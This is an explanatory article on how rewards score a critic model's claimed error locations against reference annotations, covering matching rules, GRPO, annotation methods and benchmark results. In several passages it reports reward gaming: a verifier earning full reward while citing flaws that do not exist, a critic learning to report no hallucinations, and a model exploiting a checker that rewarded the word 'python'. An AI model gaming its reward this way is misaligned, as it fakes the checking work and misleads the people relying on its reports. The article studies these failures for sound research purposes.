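# Scoring whether a critic's claimed error locations match reference errors

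## What a localisation reward compares

A critic is a language model that reads another model's output and reports the errors in it. Developers train critics because language models now write far more than people can check, and some of it, such as a long mathematical proof, takes even an expert a long time to check. A critic's report usually contains a prose explanation, a location claim (the step or passage where the critic places the error) and a verdict (an overall judgement, such as "correct" or "contains an error").

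Reinforcement learning is one way to train a critic. The critic writes a report, and a program or a second model scores it. This score is called the reward, and training makes reports with high rewards more likely. For the reward to depend on location, annotators must first record where the errors are. The localisation reward is the score a matching rule gives when it compares the critic's claimed locations with these recorded errors, called reference errors.

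A short case comes from *ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, a set of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A language model's solution begins like this, with steps numbered from 0:

- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° and gets cos 568° = cos 208°.
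- Step 2 applies the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3 notes that cosine is an even function and gets cos 28°.

The identity in step 2 lacks a minus sign, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The right answer is 152. The experts annotated this solution with the single number 2. A good critic might write that step 2 loses a minus sign, give 2 as its location claim and return the verdict "contains an error". The simplest matching rule compares the critic's 2 with the experts' 2 and gives a reward of 1, regardless of the explanation.

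### Why a verdict alone is weak evidence

A verdict has only two values, so a critic can be right without having found anything. Of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, 2,221 contain an error, so a critic that always answered "contains an error" would be correct on about 65% of them. On the subset drawn from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems, it would be correct on about 76%.

Guessing is the smaller problem, because a balanced test set exposes it. A critic can also reach the right verdict while citing a flaw it made up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in a proof verifier rewarded according to how close its score for a proof was to the experts' score. Given a flawed proof, the verifier could get the full reward by predicting the right low score while describing problems that did not exist.

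In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models that reach the right verdict also give an adequate reason. Seven models chose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. A separate model then judged whether the reason given for each correct choice identified the relevant error or criterion. On a subset of 245 hard items, it judged that the reason did so for 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, but for only 44.4% of those by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

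Newer models show a gap too. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model configurations on judging 888 model-written proofs. On the invalid proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh gave the right verdict 73.3% of the time, but its score fell to 55.1 when the grading also covered reasons and error locations. The average fall was 12.3 points. A right verdict with poorly matched reasons still earns half credit, so the fall probably understates how often the reasons were faulty.

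A location claim is better evidence because it can be checked against a record and is harder to get right by luck. Faulty solutions in ProcessBench's OlympiadBench subset have 8.9 steps on average, so a critic picking a step at random would be right about one time in nine. It could do better by favouring early steps, where many of the errors lie. A critic could also pick the right step for the wrong reason, for example by naming step 2 of the cosine solution but objecting to something there that is correct.

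### The forms a claim can take

What a matching rule can compare depends on the form in which the critic states the location.

| Form of claim | In the cosine example | Matching rule it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| One step index | 2 | Compare two numbers, for equality or for closeness |
| The index −1 | −1, meaning "no error" | Equality only: −1 is a code, and is not "one step away" from step 0 |
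| A set of steps | {2, 3} | Compare two sets, or compare a correct/incorrect label for each step |
| Character ranges | The characters of the false identity | Count the characters that critic and reference both mark |
| A prose description | "The reflection of the angle loses a minus sign" | Have a person or a second model decide whether claim and annotation describe the same error |

The single index is common in mathematics because the steps after a mistake are hard to label. Suppose a step computes x = 2 where the true value is 3. Later steps may follow every rule of algebra but still use the wrong number, so it is debatable whether they are correct, as Zheng and colleagues point out. In the cosine solution, for example, step 3 correctly states that cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but the solution is already wrong by then. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids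 this difficulty by labelling prefixes, where a prefix is the solution up to a given step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels change at most once, at the first error.

The critic that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained in *DeepCritic* follows this pattern. It critiques each step in order and labels the step 1 (correct) or −1 (incorrect). Its final answer is the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if it finds none. The notation is easy to misread because −1 marks a step as incorrect but, as a final answer, means that the critic found no errors. DeepCritic also numbers steps from 1, while ProcessBench numbers them from 0, so a matching rule that mixed the two conventions would give a critic no reward for correctly locating an error.

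A proof can contain a minor error before the one that invalidates it. One proof in AdvancedMathBench argues that, among curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 contains a small sign-convention error. Step 9 treats a stationary solution as the minimum without first proving that a minimum exists, which invalidates the proof. Annotating only the first error would mark step 5. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts record the first fatal error (step 9) and, separately, the recoverable errors before it (step 5).

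When a record contains several errors, the critic's claim is naturally a set of locations. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal reasoning, treats finding the first error and finding all errors as different tasks. A critic can also label every step, as in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), where a model called Scout reads the record of an AI agent's actions and marks each step correct or incorrect.

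A critic has to identify errors in summaries and ordinary answers by passage, because these texts have no numbered steps. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to find hallucinations, which in their setting are passages that the source document does not support. The critic lists the unsupported segments, then a program searches for each one in the text being checked and records the positions of its first and last characters.

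Prose claims are the most flexible and the hardest to score. Kong and colleagues count a claim as a match only if it points to an annotated step, gives materially the same reason as the expert, and has support in the proof's text. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, applies these conditions, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The model's mistakes become part of the reward.

### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

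When both the claim and the reference cover a stretch of text, a plain yes or no throws away most of the information. Let P be the set of characters that the critic marks and G the set that the reference marks, with vertical bars for "number of characters in". Four measures then recur:

- precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, the share of the critic's marks that fall on the reference error
- recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the reference error that the critic marked
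- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two
- intersection over union (IoU) = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, the characters both mark divided by the characters either marks

Suppose the reference error occupies characters 101 to 140 and the critic marks 121 to 180. The reference has 40 characters, the claim has 60, and they share 20. Precision is 20/60, or 0.33, and recall is 20/40, or 0.50, so F1 is 0.40. The two spans together cover 80 characters, so IoU is 20/80, or 0.25. The same formulas work for sets of steps instead of characters.

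*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinated passages, uses F1 over tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as its main measure. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), the report on a hallucination-detection competition, scores location by IoU over characters, as does *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025).

If the output has no error and the critic marks nothing, both sets are empty and the formulas divide zero by zero. The designer of the rule has to choose a value for this case, and Su and colleagues chose 1.

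F1 has a second meaning in this literature. Zheng and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors (where the critic must name the right step) and one on correct solutions. A critic that scores 40% on the first group and 80% on the second gets an F1 of 53%, and one that always answers −1 (no error) gets zero. This F1 is computed over a whole test set, whereas overlap F1 can score a single claim and so can serve as a reward.

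### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Several of these projects, DeepCritic among them, train their critics with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each input the model writes a group of different answers, here several critiques of the same solution. The matching rule scores each critique. GRPO then computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

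Training makes a critique more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token of a critique receives the same advantage, so if a critique names the right step after an invented explanation, training reinforces both the invented explanation and the correct claim.

If one critique in a group of eight hits the reference step and earns 1 while the other seven earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation, dividing by eight, is about 0.331. The hit gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about 2.65, and each miss gets about −0.38. Dividing by seven, the other common convention, gives 2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice and on the group size. If four of the eight had been hits, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success gets a much larger advantage than a common one.

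Because of the division, the absolute size of a reward hardly matters. Giving 10 for a hit instead of 1 leaves every advantage in the group unchanged. If all eight critiques miss but the rule gives one of them 0.1 for coming close, that critique again receives an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if it had been a perfect answer.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the reward on that input, whether all eight attempts hit or all eight miss.

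Strict matching rules often give little training signal. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports that requiring Scout's labels to be right on every step gives almost none, because a single wrong label reduces the reward to zero. For example, a hypothetical critic that labels each of 50 steps correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 50 right in about 0.5% of its attempts. About 96% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

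### The matching rule as an incentive

A benchmark uses a matching rule to rank existing critics, while training uses the rule as an incentive to change a critic's behaviour. A rule that ranks critics well can still be a poor incentive, so a rule used in training must also be judged by the behaviour it encourages.

The choice between F1 and IoU matters little for a benchmark, but it can change which critiques a reward encourages. *SHAM-Bench* observes that for any fixed pair of marked sets each is a monotonic function of the other (IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)), so the two should rank systems similarly. If three critiques in one GRPO group have F1 scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, their mean is 0.53 and the middle critique is encouraged, with an advantage of about 0.16. The same critiques have IoU scores of 0, 0.43 and 1, with a mean of 0.48, so the middle critique is discouraged, with an advantage of about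 −0.12, even though the order of the three is unchanged.

Research on reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, supports the same conclusion. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers that the model being trained tends to produce. A less accurate reward model can therefore be more effective for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some ranking errors harm training while others are harmless or even helpful, a distinction that ordinary ranking accuracy ignores. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that evaluation metrics are often poorly calibrated, which may cause problems when they are used as rewards. None of this work tested rules for matching error locations, though the argument about nearly equal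 rewards does not depend on where the rewards come from.

Su and colleagues used overlap F1, a reasonable way to compare finished systems, to reward their critic's location claims. During training, precision stayed fairly high while recall gradually fell, because the critic was learning to report no hallucinations.

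## How reference error locations are made, and how far they can be trusted

A critic scored against reference annotations is rewarded for matching them, including their mistakes and conventions. Developers produce these annotations in four main ways: experts read the output, a model completes it from different points, a program reruns it with one action changed, or people mark passages in it. These methods do not all locate the same thing, so whether a critic's claimed location counts as correct can depend on which one was used.

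### Experts who look for the first wrong step

Expert time is expensive, so Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, spent most of it on solutions that divided their own critic. They sampled solutions from strong reasoning models and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each one as a short series of steps. The critic then checked each solution several times, each time giving the index of the first wrong step or −1. From these answers they computed a consistency score:

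consistency = checks that gave the most common answer / all checks

If eight checks gave 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 2 and −1, the consistency would be 3/8, or 0.375. The experts received solutions with consistency below 0.25 in the first stage and below 0.5 in the second, so they would receive this one only in the second stage. These uncertain cases took 80% of the annotation budget, and the other 20% went to solutions on which the critic was consistent, to catch its confident mistakes. After several rounds, Wu and colleagues had over 40,000 expert annotations.

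Three experts independently read each solution, with a reference solution at hand, and recorded the first wrong step and a brief reason. They skipped a flawed step if two or three sentences could fix it and a definite error came later. Wu and colleagues kept an annotation if all three experts found the solution correct, or if at least two placed an error within a two-step window, because some errors extend over several steps. The reference gives a single index, even though the experts may have named neighbouring steps.

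Choosing cases where the critic's judgments conflict gathers many debatable labels, because experts may disagree about those cases too. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues removed the cases that were highly ambiguous even for experts, along with the trivially easy ones.

### Completing the solution from each step

Yang and colleagues trained one version of DeepCritic on labels made without human annotators. They took solutions with a wrong final answer, cut each one off after every step in turn, and had the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complete each truncated solution several times. They labeled a step as the reference error if every completion from that step and from all later steps failed, and more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeeded. If no step met both conditions, they discarded the solution.

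Suppose a solution has five steps and the model makes eight attempts from each step. If 7, 6, 5, 0 and 0 attempts succeed, the reference error is step 4. If the counts are 7, 6, 3, 0 and 0, the solution is excluded, because step 3 counts as neither safe nor hopeless.

The procedure measures whether one model can still reach the right answer. If that model works around a false statement, the label moves to a later step. Solutions that end in the right answer can also contain wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to GSM8K, a set of school problems, and in 51.8% of those to the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Yang and colleagues accepted such a solution as free of errors only if more than half of the completions from every intermediate step reached the right answer. A flawed argument that leaves the answer intact can still pass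 this test, and a critic that found the flaw would get no credit.

### Rerunning an agent with one action changed

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) locates errors in failed runs by AI agents, which search the web, run code and pass results to one another, and whose records can be very long. The reference is the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would turn failure into success. To find it, an analyser model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the run together with the right answer. Working through the steps in order, it proposes a small correction to each that does not reveal the whole solution, and the agents redo everything after that step. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the reference error.

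In one of their cases, agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula and gave the wrong one. Some code failed at step 6, and a small model attributed the wrong answer to that failure. The decisive error was at step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. A critic that reported the code failure would have found a real fault but earned no credit for its location.

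Agents rarely act the same way twice, so a rerun may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. If every rerun had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, and 20 harmless steps came before the decisive one, the search would stop too early about 64% of the time. An analyser that knows the answer may also give too much help. Both effects move labels towards the start of the run.

Zhang and colleagues also turned successful runs into failed ones. They corrupted one action at a randomly chosen step, let the agents continue, and recorded that step as the error if the run then failed. These labels are more reliable because the original run had succeeded without the fault. Together, the two methods produced over 2,000 labelled runs.

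Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that human annotators cannot apply the decisive-error test, because they have no perfect replacement action and cannot regenerate the run. Failures also often come from several mistakes, and if either of two errors is enough to ruin a run, correcting one will not rescue it. Yeh and colleagues therefore label a set of steps, each of which must be wrong given what came before it, remain uncorrected and contribute to the failure.

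### Marking unsupported passages

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used human annotators to locate natural errors, partly because planted errors can differ substantially from them. Language models wrote the nearly 18,000 responses in the dataset from supplied documents or data. Two annotators worked independently on each response, marking every passage that the source contradicted or did not support. A third review followed if their marks differed considerably.

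In this dataset, a true statement can count as an error. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source does not mention cards, the annotators mark the passage, even though the restaurant may well take them. A critic that checked the claim against outside facts could miss this error and lose recall. Niu and colleagues added an extra tag to unsupported passages that may be true. They also tagged another debatable case, where a model treated an empty data field as "no".

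### One solution, several defensible answers

A solution that Yang and colleagues print in full shows how far the definitions can diverge. The task is to find the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5, which is 1. The steps, numbered from 1, run as follows:

- Step 1 plans to work out the remainders of small powers of 2.
- Step 2 finds them correctly: 1, 2, 4 and 3 for 2⁰ to 2³.
- Step 3 claims that multiplying the remainders of two neighbouring powers gives the remainder of the next power. This is false: the first two give 1 × 2 = 2, but the next remainder is 4.
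- Step 4 tries to use the pattern and contradicts itself, giving the remainder of 2⁵ as both 3 and 2.
- Step 5 correctly writes 2⁸ as (2⁴)², with remainder 1, and then concludes that the answer is 3.

The first false step is step 3. The completion test could give step 5, because a competent model continuing from step 3 or 4 could still divide 256 by 5 and reach the right answer, but it could not once step 5 had given the wrong one. The decisive-error test could even give step 1, if the analyser replaced the harmless opening plan with a more direct one. Yang and colleagues' trained critic accepted the rule in step 3 and placed the error at step 4.

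### Where one step ends and the next begins

An index also depends on how the solution is split into steps. Language models usually separate steps with blank lines, but some insert one after nearly every sentence and others insert hardly any. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all line breaks and had a model insert new ones so that each step would be a complete piece of reasoning. The model changed the wording of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers dropped those whose final answer had changed.

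The way a solution is divided into steps can change its reference error location. In the cosine solution from ProcessBench, step 2 states the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and also applies it to 208°. Another division could leave the identity in step 2 and move its application to step 3. An annotator looking for the first false statement would then mark step 2, while one looking for the first wrong value would mark step 3. If the reference were step 2, a critic that answered step 3 would get no reward under exact matching, even though it had found the mistake. Joining steps 0 and 1 would also move the reference from step 2 to step 1 without changing the mathematics.

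Misses by one step are common. Wu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on ProcessBench without reference solutions, taking the majority of eight answers. The model scored 84.7% on the exact index, 90.4% when a neighbouring step also counted, and 96.2% on the verdict alone. About half of the errors it detected but misplaced were one step away. Some of these misses are real mistakes, and others probably reflect where the solution was split into steps.

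### How often annotators agree

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics. If the three disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, used three annotators per solution and discarded about 15% of solutions.

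| Annotated outputs | Question put to annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, faulty GSM8K solutions | Which step is the first wrong one? | First three experts unanimous on 66.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, faulty Omni-MATH solutions | Which step is the first wrong one? | First three experts unanimous on 47.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, correct Omni-MATH solutions | Is any step wrong? | First three experts unanimous on 80.1% |
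| Wu and colleagues, faulty solutions in their test set | Which step is the first wrong one? | Three experts agree on 76.8% to 100%, depending on school level |
| Niu and colleagues, whole responses | Is anything unsupported? | 91.8% |
| Niu and colleagues, single passages | Which words are unsupported? | 78.8% |

The rows measure different things. The ProcessBench figures leave out the discarded 30%, while Wu and colleagues selected their test set for quality and accepted locations within their two-step window. But within both ProcessBench and RAGTruth, people agree more often on whether an output has an error than on where the error is.

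The ProcessBench figures allow a rough estimate of how well a single expert would do. Of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions kept in the dataset, 47.8% needed three experts to settle the label, 25.6% needed four and 26.6% needed five. On average, an expert's answer matched the final label about 83% of the time (0.478 + 0.256 × 3/4 + 0.266 × 3/5). This overstates a single expert's accuracy, because the experts' own votes decided the label and the most disputed solutions had been removed. A critic could beat 83% by learning which step most experts would choose, but its exact-match score would still be limited to below 100% because it could not reliably predict labels that depend on which experts happened to read the solution.

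The ceiling on exact scores is much lower for marked passages. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) used a test set of 154 examples with 1,665 sets of marks from individual annotators, about eleven per example. It held out one annotator at a time and scored that person's marks, as if a critic had produced them, against the text that a majority of the other annotators had marked. Exact span F1, which counts a passage only if both boundaries match, averaged 0.288. Character F1 was 0.653 and IoU was 0.561. A critic with an exact span F1 of 0.29 on this test would thus score about as well as a typical human annotator.

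Much of the disagreement is about where an error starts and ends. Among 6,280 pairs of differing annotations, Belikova and Rykov found that in 22.3% both people marked the same number of separate passages, but one person's marks lay inside the other's. These boundary choices affect a critic's score. In an example from RAGTruth, a model's answer recommends an ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", while the source gives 24 to 30 weeks. The annotators marked the whole 58-character phrase. A critic that marked only the wrong numbers, "20 and 32" (nine characters), would receive a character F1 of 0.27.

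Requiring annotators to agree makes labels more accurate. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators with two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when two agreed.

### Random and systematic scoring errors

The damage that faulty scores do in training depends more on their pattern than on their number, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Let the false-positive rate be the share of wrong claims that receive a reward of 1, and the false-negative rate the share of right claims that receive 0. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the claim is right. The average rewards are then:

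- for a right claim, 1 − false-negative rate
- for a wrong claim, the false-positive rate

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so what matters is the gap between these two averages:

learning signal = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With perfect scoring, the average reward for right claims is 1 higher than for wrong claims. With 5% false positives and 25% false negatives, right claims earn 0.75 on average and wrong claims 0.05, so the gap shrinks to 0.70. If the gap is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training favours wrong claims. The training signal shrinks by exactly this factor when advantages only subtract the mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor further.

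Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, so the formula does not predict every outcome.

A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, and a model can learn to produce that property. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Both experiments rewarded answers to problems, not error locations, but a model can learn to exploit a systematic error whatever the reward measures.

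An annotator's mistake is close to a random error, except that it affects every critique of the same solution. Suppose the error is at step 3 but the reference says step 5. Critiques that correctly name step 3 get no reward. If just one critique in the group names step 5, it gets a large advantage because it is the only one rewarded, so training reinforces a wrong claim. Such mistakes may be frequent. Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of about 20% wrong labels for PRM800K, the human-annotated dataset on which Yang and colleagues trained another version of their critic.

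A labelling convention produces systematic errors. If the completing model is good at recovering from mistakes, its labels place errors too late, and a critic trained on them can raise its reward by naming later steps without finding more errors. Labels from a single annotating model also contain that model's habitual misjudgements. To reduce this risk, *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about audio, combines two annotating models from different families and chooses the type of human review for each example based on their agreement.

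Adding annotators reduces accidental mistakes but does not change the labeling conventions, since everyone follows the same instructions. With the extra tags in RAGTruth, a developer who does not want to train a critic to report true statements can remove those passages from the reference before computing any reward.

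## Exact match on the first wrong step

The simplest localisation reward gives credit only for the right step number. Let k be the index the critic claims and k* the reference index, with −1 meaning "no error" in both cases:

reward = 1 if k = k*, and 0 otherwise

In the cosine example, where the reference is 2, a critique that ends in 1, 3 or −1 gets a reward of 0, however good its explanation. A program can compute this reward by comparing two numbers, so it doesn't need a second model as a judge, which the critic could mislead.

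### Why the reference is the first error

This rule needs a single reference index, and the first wrong step is the natural choice because conventions differ on how to label later steps. Suppose a model answers a question about a recording, and an early step wrongly claims that a dog barks. *AudioProcessBench* counts a later step as wrong if it uses the bark to choose an answer, but as correct if it only restates the claim. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts every step after the first error as wrong. A third option is to judge each step on its own.

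Whether inherited errors count as errors can affect results greatly. In one experiment in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, a model scored the steps of eight attempts at a task, and the scores were used to choose which attempt to keep. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the scorer, the chosen attempts were right 64.2% of the time when inherited errors counted and 50.9% when they did not. With the non-thinking version of the same model, they were right less often when inherited errors counted (49.1%) than when they did not (52.8%).

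All of these conventions agree on the first error, because no mistake comes before it. The first error is also easier to identify than the most harmful one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled the first false step in model-written solutions to hard physics questions, rather than the step most responsible for the final answer. Identifying the latter would have required a second, less reliable judgement about cause and effect.

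### The best answer for an unsure critic

Suppose the critic assigns probability p(k) to the reference index being k. If it names step k, its expected reward is p(k), because it receives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It therefore maximizes its expected reward by naming the most probable step.

Take a solution with eight steps, numbered from 1, and a critic that is sure there is an error but unsure where:

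| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is the reference error | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |

The best answer is step 2, which has an expected reward of 0.30, compared with 0.22 for step 6. If the critic picked a step at random in proportion to these probabilities, its reward would average about 0.22 (the sum of the squared probabilities), so training pushes it to give the same answer every time.

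The critic names step 2, which it gives a probability of 0.30, even though it gives steps 5 to 7 a combined probability of 0.60. A person deciding where to start reading would probably prefer to know about those three steps. The answer "2" is also the same whether the critic gives that step a probability of 0.30 or 0.95. And because −1 is scored the same way as a step number, an unsure critic may score best by reporting no error.

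The restriction to one index is also the main strength of the rule. If the critic could answer "steps 5 to 7" and earn full credit whenever the error was among them, it would double its expected reward without getting any better at locating errors. It could even answer "steps 1 to 8" and always be right. Exact match prevents this as long as the program reads only one final answer from each critique, so the critic can raise its expected reward only by predicting the reference index better.

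### Groups without a hit

The drawback is that many critiques receive no reward. If a critic names the right step with probability h, and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight critiques contains no hit is (1 − h)⁸. For h = 5%, this is about 66%. Those groups provide no training signal for GRPO, so about two thirds of the computation is wasted. Doubling the group size to sixteen still leaves 44% of groups without a hit.

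A hit rate of 5% is realistic for an untrained critic. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, identified the first wrong step in 4.8% of the faulty solutions from OlympiadBench. The formula understates the problem because it assumes the same hit rate on every solution. In practice, hits are concentrated on the easy solutions, so more of the hard ones produce groups with no hit. Wu and colleagues give partial credit to near misses because hits are sparse on hard examples.

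Another remedy is to raise the hit rate before reinforcement learning begins, and the training of DeepCritic had this effect.

### How Yang and colleagues trained DeepCritic

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They had noticed that such models tend to repeat a step's reasoning and then approve it. In the first stage, they used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write better examples. For each step of a human-labelled solution, the larger model wrote a critique, then a second one that either checked the step in a different way or looked for flaws in the first. It then merged the two into one text.

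The researchers kept a solution only if the second-round judgements agreed with the human labels on every step, which left about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions. In the kept data, the first round had approved 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps and the second round corrected those judgements, so the examples included critiques that reverse an earlier judgement. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the 7B model to imitate these critiques.

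After this stage alone, the model identified the first wrong step in 32.8% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions, up from 15.0%. At those average rates, the chance that a group of eight contains no hit falls from 27% to 4%.

The second stage used GRPO with the exact-match reward and eight critiques per solution. Yang and colleagues trained two versions, one on 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and the other on 14,200 solutions with automatic, completion-based labels. Each run made two passes over its data, so the larger one generated about 650,000 critiques.

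### What the training achieved

Yang and colleagues scored their critics with the ProcessBench F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. This mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.0% on the faulty OlympiadBench solutions and 86.4% on the correct ones. Its F1 was 25.5, which reflects how rarely it found an error better than the ordinary average of 50.7 does.

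The average F1 over six test sets rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.1 with human labels and 63.5 with automatic ones. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored 58.2 on the same tests. Four of the six sets make up ProcessBench, where the average rose from about 52.4 to 66.3 with human labels and 61.9 with automatic ones.

The separate accuracies show where the improvement came from. This table compares the critic before and after reinforcement learning on the human labels:

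| ProcessBench subset | Right step named, faulty solutions | "No error", correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.5% → 60.9% | 92.7% → 94.3% | 59.2 → 74.0 |
| MATH | 47.0% → 64.3% | 87.7% → 84.2% | 61.2 → 72.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8% → 52.3% | 76.7% → 72.9% | 46.0 → 60.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 30.2% → 48.0% | 75.1% → 71.0% | 43.0 → 57.2 |

The critic's accuracy at finding the first wrong step in faulty solutions was 17 to 20 percentage points higher on every subset. On the three harder subsets, the critic also wrongly rejected more of the correct solutions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from reporting errors more often, and part from locating them more accurately. The published accuracies do not separate these two effects, because a faulty solution counts as a failure whether the critic reports no error or names the wrong step.

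These results show that the exact-match reward can train a useful critic once the starting model has a reasonable hit rate. Yang and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a different localisation reward, so it is unclear whether exact match works better than the alternatives. The results also don't settle whether human labels are worth their cost, because the human-labelled set was almost three times as large.

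### Step critics in 2026

Newer critics perform much better than DeepCritic, which dates from 2025, and some were trained without a reward for locating errors. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a critic write out its reasoning, label each step and then judge whether the solution was correct. Only the final judgement affected the reward. With 3,200 training solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench.

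Another approach is to train only on better examples. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution sixteen times and took a majority vote on every step. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic on the results, without human labels or known answers.

| Critic | Training for the task | ProcessBench F1 (average of four subsets) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic, 7B (Yang and colleagues) | Supervised, then exact-match reward | 66.3 |
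| ScalePRM, 14B (Rahman and colleagues) | Supervised, on majority-vote labels | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None, prompt only | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompt only | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B (Fan and colleagues) | Reward for the verdict only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, prompt only | 87.9 |

Fan and colleagues' result makes it unclear why anyone should reward location. They argue that a model which checks the steps properly is more likely to reach the right verdict, so rewarding the verdict also improves the checking. This depends on the starting model. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model underlying DeepCritic, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model learns to detect wrong solutions without locating the error. Their method also brought smaller gains on records of AI agents, where a failure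 may come from something the agent never did. On AgentProcessBench, the 4B model's accuracy in finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The case for rewarding location is therefore strongest for weaker starting models and for tasks where knowing the right verdict is little help in locating the error.

The newest general models do better still on the easier problems. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 identified the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from the GSM8K and MATH subsets and accepted 97 of 100 correct ones. This corresponds to an F1 of about 91. However, the model had a reference derivation to compare with, and the sample excluded the two harder subsets.

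Detecting that a ProcessBench solution is faulty is now much easier than finding the exact step. Wu and colleagues' critic, working without reference solutions, scored an F1 of 93.8 when any claimed error in a faulty solution counted as a success, but 76.8 when it had to identify the exact step. They attribute the high detection scores partly to the benchmark's age. Its solutions come from models that did not reason at length before answering, and such models make more elementary mistakes.

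Scores are much lower on harder material. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, on 107 faulty solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Without the reference answer, the models named the exact first error in 26% of cases on average. The labels are also less certain. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time. An exact-match reward on such material would therefore be sparse and noisy.

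### A right index with a wrong explanation

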